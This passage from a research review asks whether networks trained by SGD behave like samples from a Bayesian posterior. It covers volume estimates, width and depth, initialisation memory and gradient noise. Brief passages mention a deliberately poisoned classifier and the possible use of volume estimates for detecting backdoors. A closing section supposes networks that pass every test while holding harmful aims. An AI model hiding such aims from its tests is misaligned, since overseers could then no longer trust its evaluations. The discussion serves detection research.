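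Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flatter directions more often and corrected for this by importance sampling. They found these directions in large networks using the record of squared gradients that Adam, a common optimiser, keeps during training. The corrected estimate is right on average and can't be negative, so the chance that it is a million times too large is at most one in a million. Larger estimates are therefore almost always more accurate. Scherlis and Belrose also weighted each point by its density under the initialisation distribution, because some directions don't affect the predictions and would make the ordinary volume infinite.

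For Pythia 31M, this gave a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million, or about 27 nats per weight. The figure depends on the chosen limit, and a limit ten times stricter would raise the exponent by about 15 million.

The poisoned image classifier was trained to fail on held-out images. It had a smaller volume than the normal one, even when the researchers measured volume on ordinary training images, where the two behaved indistinguishably. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour, but they haven't tested this.

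The comparison covers only two regions, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that individual regions need not be large if there are many of them. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct approach, measuring the prior probability of all the initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, and comparing it with the volume of the final region would test the hypothesis quantitatively.

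### Opposite effects of width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about guess and check for a simpler problem. The learner has to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. It represents its answer as a product of several matrices, which act like the layers of a network. In the paper's experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the learner got 15 measurements, so infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements. But the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning every row was a multiple of a single row. Such a matrix has only nine free numbers, so a learner that favours low rank can recover it.

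Guess and check does worse as the matrices in the product get wider, until fitting the measurements gives no advantage over a single random draw. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured combinations of entries carry no information about the unmeasured ones. The reweighting therefore has the same average strength inside the set A as outside it, and the probability of A stays at p.

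Greater depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. The probability that guess and check fits the measurements but fails to generalise shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. In the experiments with linear layers, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

The theorem about width doesn't cover ReLU units, the most common kind, which output zero for any negative input. The theorem about depth is narrower because it requires linear layers, a rank-one target and a rescaled prior. Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess and check worse on real images, so the effect of depth must depend on the task or the type of network.

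### More training data

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, extended the comparison to 600 training images. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights and an algorithm from physics called Wang–Landau sampling. The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings and keeps an estimate, g, of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower g, and accepts a move to one with a higher g with probability equal to the old g divided by the new one.

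Each visit to a combination raises its g, which makes later visits less likely. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, g is nearly correct, up to a constant factor. This method also uses reweighting, with a weight of 1/g, so that the walk visits very rare accuracies about as often as typical ones. The longest run took 645 hours.

The researchers tested three networks on images of digits and of clothing, with ten classes in each set. The table gives average test accuracies over these six cases. The random networks are typical ones that fit all the training images.

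| Training images | Random networks | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random networks and SGD fell from 23 percentage points to 8.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the volumes of different solutions matter more as data accumulate. But between 300 and 600 images, the gap grew slightly in three of the six cases. Random networks made about 1.5 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600, so much of the narrowing reflects improvement in both kinds of network.

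Gradient descent on all the images at once did better on average than SGD, so the advantage over random networks doesn't come from the noise of small batches.

The paper also summarises a study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues that used more data. In many of its tasks, typical low-loss networks did at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, though in one task the typical networks' advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

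### Random networks that fit wrong labels

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang prove that random networks with continuous weights can generalise, even when some training labels are wrong. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could compute the true function. With n correctly labelled training examples, the random network's error rate on new inputs is then at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

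This is because the large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. Some of its units copy the small network, and the rest have biases so negative that they always output zero, so the weights leaving these inactive units can take any value. If the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000, about 99 per cent of the large network's weights are free. The remaining weights must stay within narrow ranges, which limits the prior probability of these networks but doesn't make it negligible.

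A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most about e^(−tn). More examples therefore make inaccurate networks exponentially less likely, while the copies of the small network still fit.

If m labels are wrong, the network has to memorise them, and the bound becomes about W(wD + m)d/n. When a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at roughly Wε instead of falling to zero. This is informative only if W is small or errors are very rare. For a network with 1,000 units per layer, Wε reaches 1 when one label in a thousand is wrong, and a bound of 1 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

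Both bounds grow with the width, so they don't contradict the finding by Alexander and colleagues that random draws fail when width increases and the data stay fixed. Madhow and Wang say their learning rule is infeasible to run. Their theorems describe which networks make up the region that fits the data, but don't show that SGD ends at a typical network in that region.

### Memory of the starting point

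The results of a process that had reached the posterior would not depend on where it began. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this by changing the overall scale of the random initial weights. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten runs at each of 25 scales.

With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every scale of initial weights, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this spread.

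A change in the prior is unlikely to explain the spread of 26.5 percentage points in SGD's accuracy. The network rescales its internal signals after most layers, so multiplying the initial weights by a constant should have little effect on which functions random weights compute, or on a posterior over those functions.

Other training settings removed most or all of this memory.

| Training method, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy, percentage points |
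|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| A well-tuned standard recipe for SGD | 0.0 |

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten. For plain SGD, they propose summing the squared learning rate over all steps and dividing by the batch size. By this measure, one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1 counts as much as 10,000 epochs at 0.001, which helps explain why training for 5,000 epochs made so little difference.

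Sampling from the posterior requires that the outcome of training not depend on the starting point, but this isn't sufficient, since a method that always ended at the same network would also meet that requirement. Adam's outcome depended less on the initial scale than plain SGD's did, yet Scherlis and Belrose suggest that volume has less influence on where methods like Adam end. These methods rescale each step according to past gradients, which may partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of weight space. The experiment also varied only the scale of the initial weights, so the outcome may still depend on other features of the starting point.

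### Drift among equally good solutions

SGD can also end at some solutions more readily than others when all of them compute the same function. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy their input, using training labels that contained random noise. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so every pair on the curve ab = 1 is a perfect solution.

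Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise would stop wherever it met the curve. SGD reached the curve quickly, then drifted slowly along it and settled at a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, depending on where it started. These are the points on the curve where the gradients from individual examples have the smallest average squared size. That average is 4(a² + b²), which is 8 when both weights are 1 and 17 when they are 2 and 1/2. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if the loss included a small multiple of this quantity, so it moves towards solutions where the gradient noise is weaker.

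Under a posterior with a standard Gaussian prior, the value of a varies from draw to draw even with unlimited data, typically between about 0.65 and 1.5 on the positive branch.

In larger networks, the solution that SGD favours depends on the noise in the labels. If the noise variance is 16 times as large in one direction as in another, the first layer stretches its input twice as much in the noisier direction. With plentiful data, the posterior for the same squared-error loss would not depend on the noise in this way. Writing each weight matrix as a product of two left the set of possible functions unchanged, but the weights that SGD learned then collapsed to zero. The trained networks closely matched the predicted solutions, though the paper doesn't prove that SGD always converges to them.

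All of these solutions give the same outputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. The experiment shows that the posterior can predict a trained network's answers correctly and still mispredict how it computes them.

### The order of the limits

Theorists often study the limits of very low noise and very long training, and the result can depend on which limit they take first. Suppose the loss has two valleys and training starts in the shallower one. Without noise, the weights stay in that valley however long training lasts. With a little noise and unlimited time, their distribution reaches the posterior, which puts nearly all its probability on the deeper valley as the noise falls. If the valleys are equally deep, the posterior favours the wider one, while noiseless training still stays in the valley where it started.

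A calculation about a low-noise posterior may not describe ordinary training, because training lasts a limited time, even though it also has little noise. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) treat the question of which pattern the data and the prior favour most as separate from whether an optimiser reaches it.

The posterior can still describe training well in particular cases. Lavie and colleagues calculated it for a small attention network that learns to copy the previous token, and predicted that the copying pattern would appear abruptly at about 300 training examples. They confirmed the transition both by sampling from the posterior and by training the network normally with Adam.

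### Test accuracy is not intention

Nearly all of these comparisons measure test accuracy or labels on a test set, and none measures a network's aims. Suppose 1 per cent of the posterior is networks that behave well on every test but have harmful aims, while SGD produces such networks in half of its runs. If these networks are as accurate as the others, comparing average accuracies would show perfect agreement between SGD and the posterior.

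The poisoned classifier comes closest to testing for hidden behaviour, but its failures were ordinary mistakes that researchers had trained it to make. Nobody has compared how often SGD and the posterior produce networks with different aims.

### When the posterior is a usable guide

The evidence supports using the posterior to predict what training produces only under certain conditions:

- Training has forgotten its starting point. Developers can check part of this by changing the scale and random seed of the initial weights and seeing whether the property of interest changes.
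- The prior in the calculation matches the training method. With Langevin sampling, weight decay and noise determine the prior, whereas a short run of SGD may depend mainly on the initialisation.
- The solutions being compared differ greatly in posterior probability. Mingard and colleagues found agreement across many orders of magnitude, but changes in training settings could still alter the probabilities somewhat.
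- The amount of data is large relative to the width of the network. Random draws did much worse than trained networks when there were only a few dozen examples, and in the matrix problem they became useless as width increased.
- Training can reach the solutions that hold most of the posterior. This fails in the binary perceptron, where almost all solutions are isolated.
- The question is about what the network outputs. The way it divides a computation among its layers can depend on gradient noise that the posterior leaves out.

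If only some of these conditions hold, the posterior may still predict the direction of a change, as it did in some of the patterning experiments. To use it to predict how often training produces an aligned network, we would need all the conditions to hold and a way to recognise alignment in the networks being compared.
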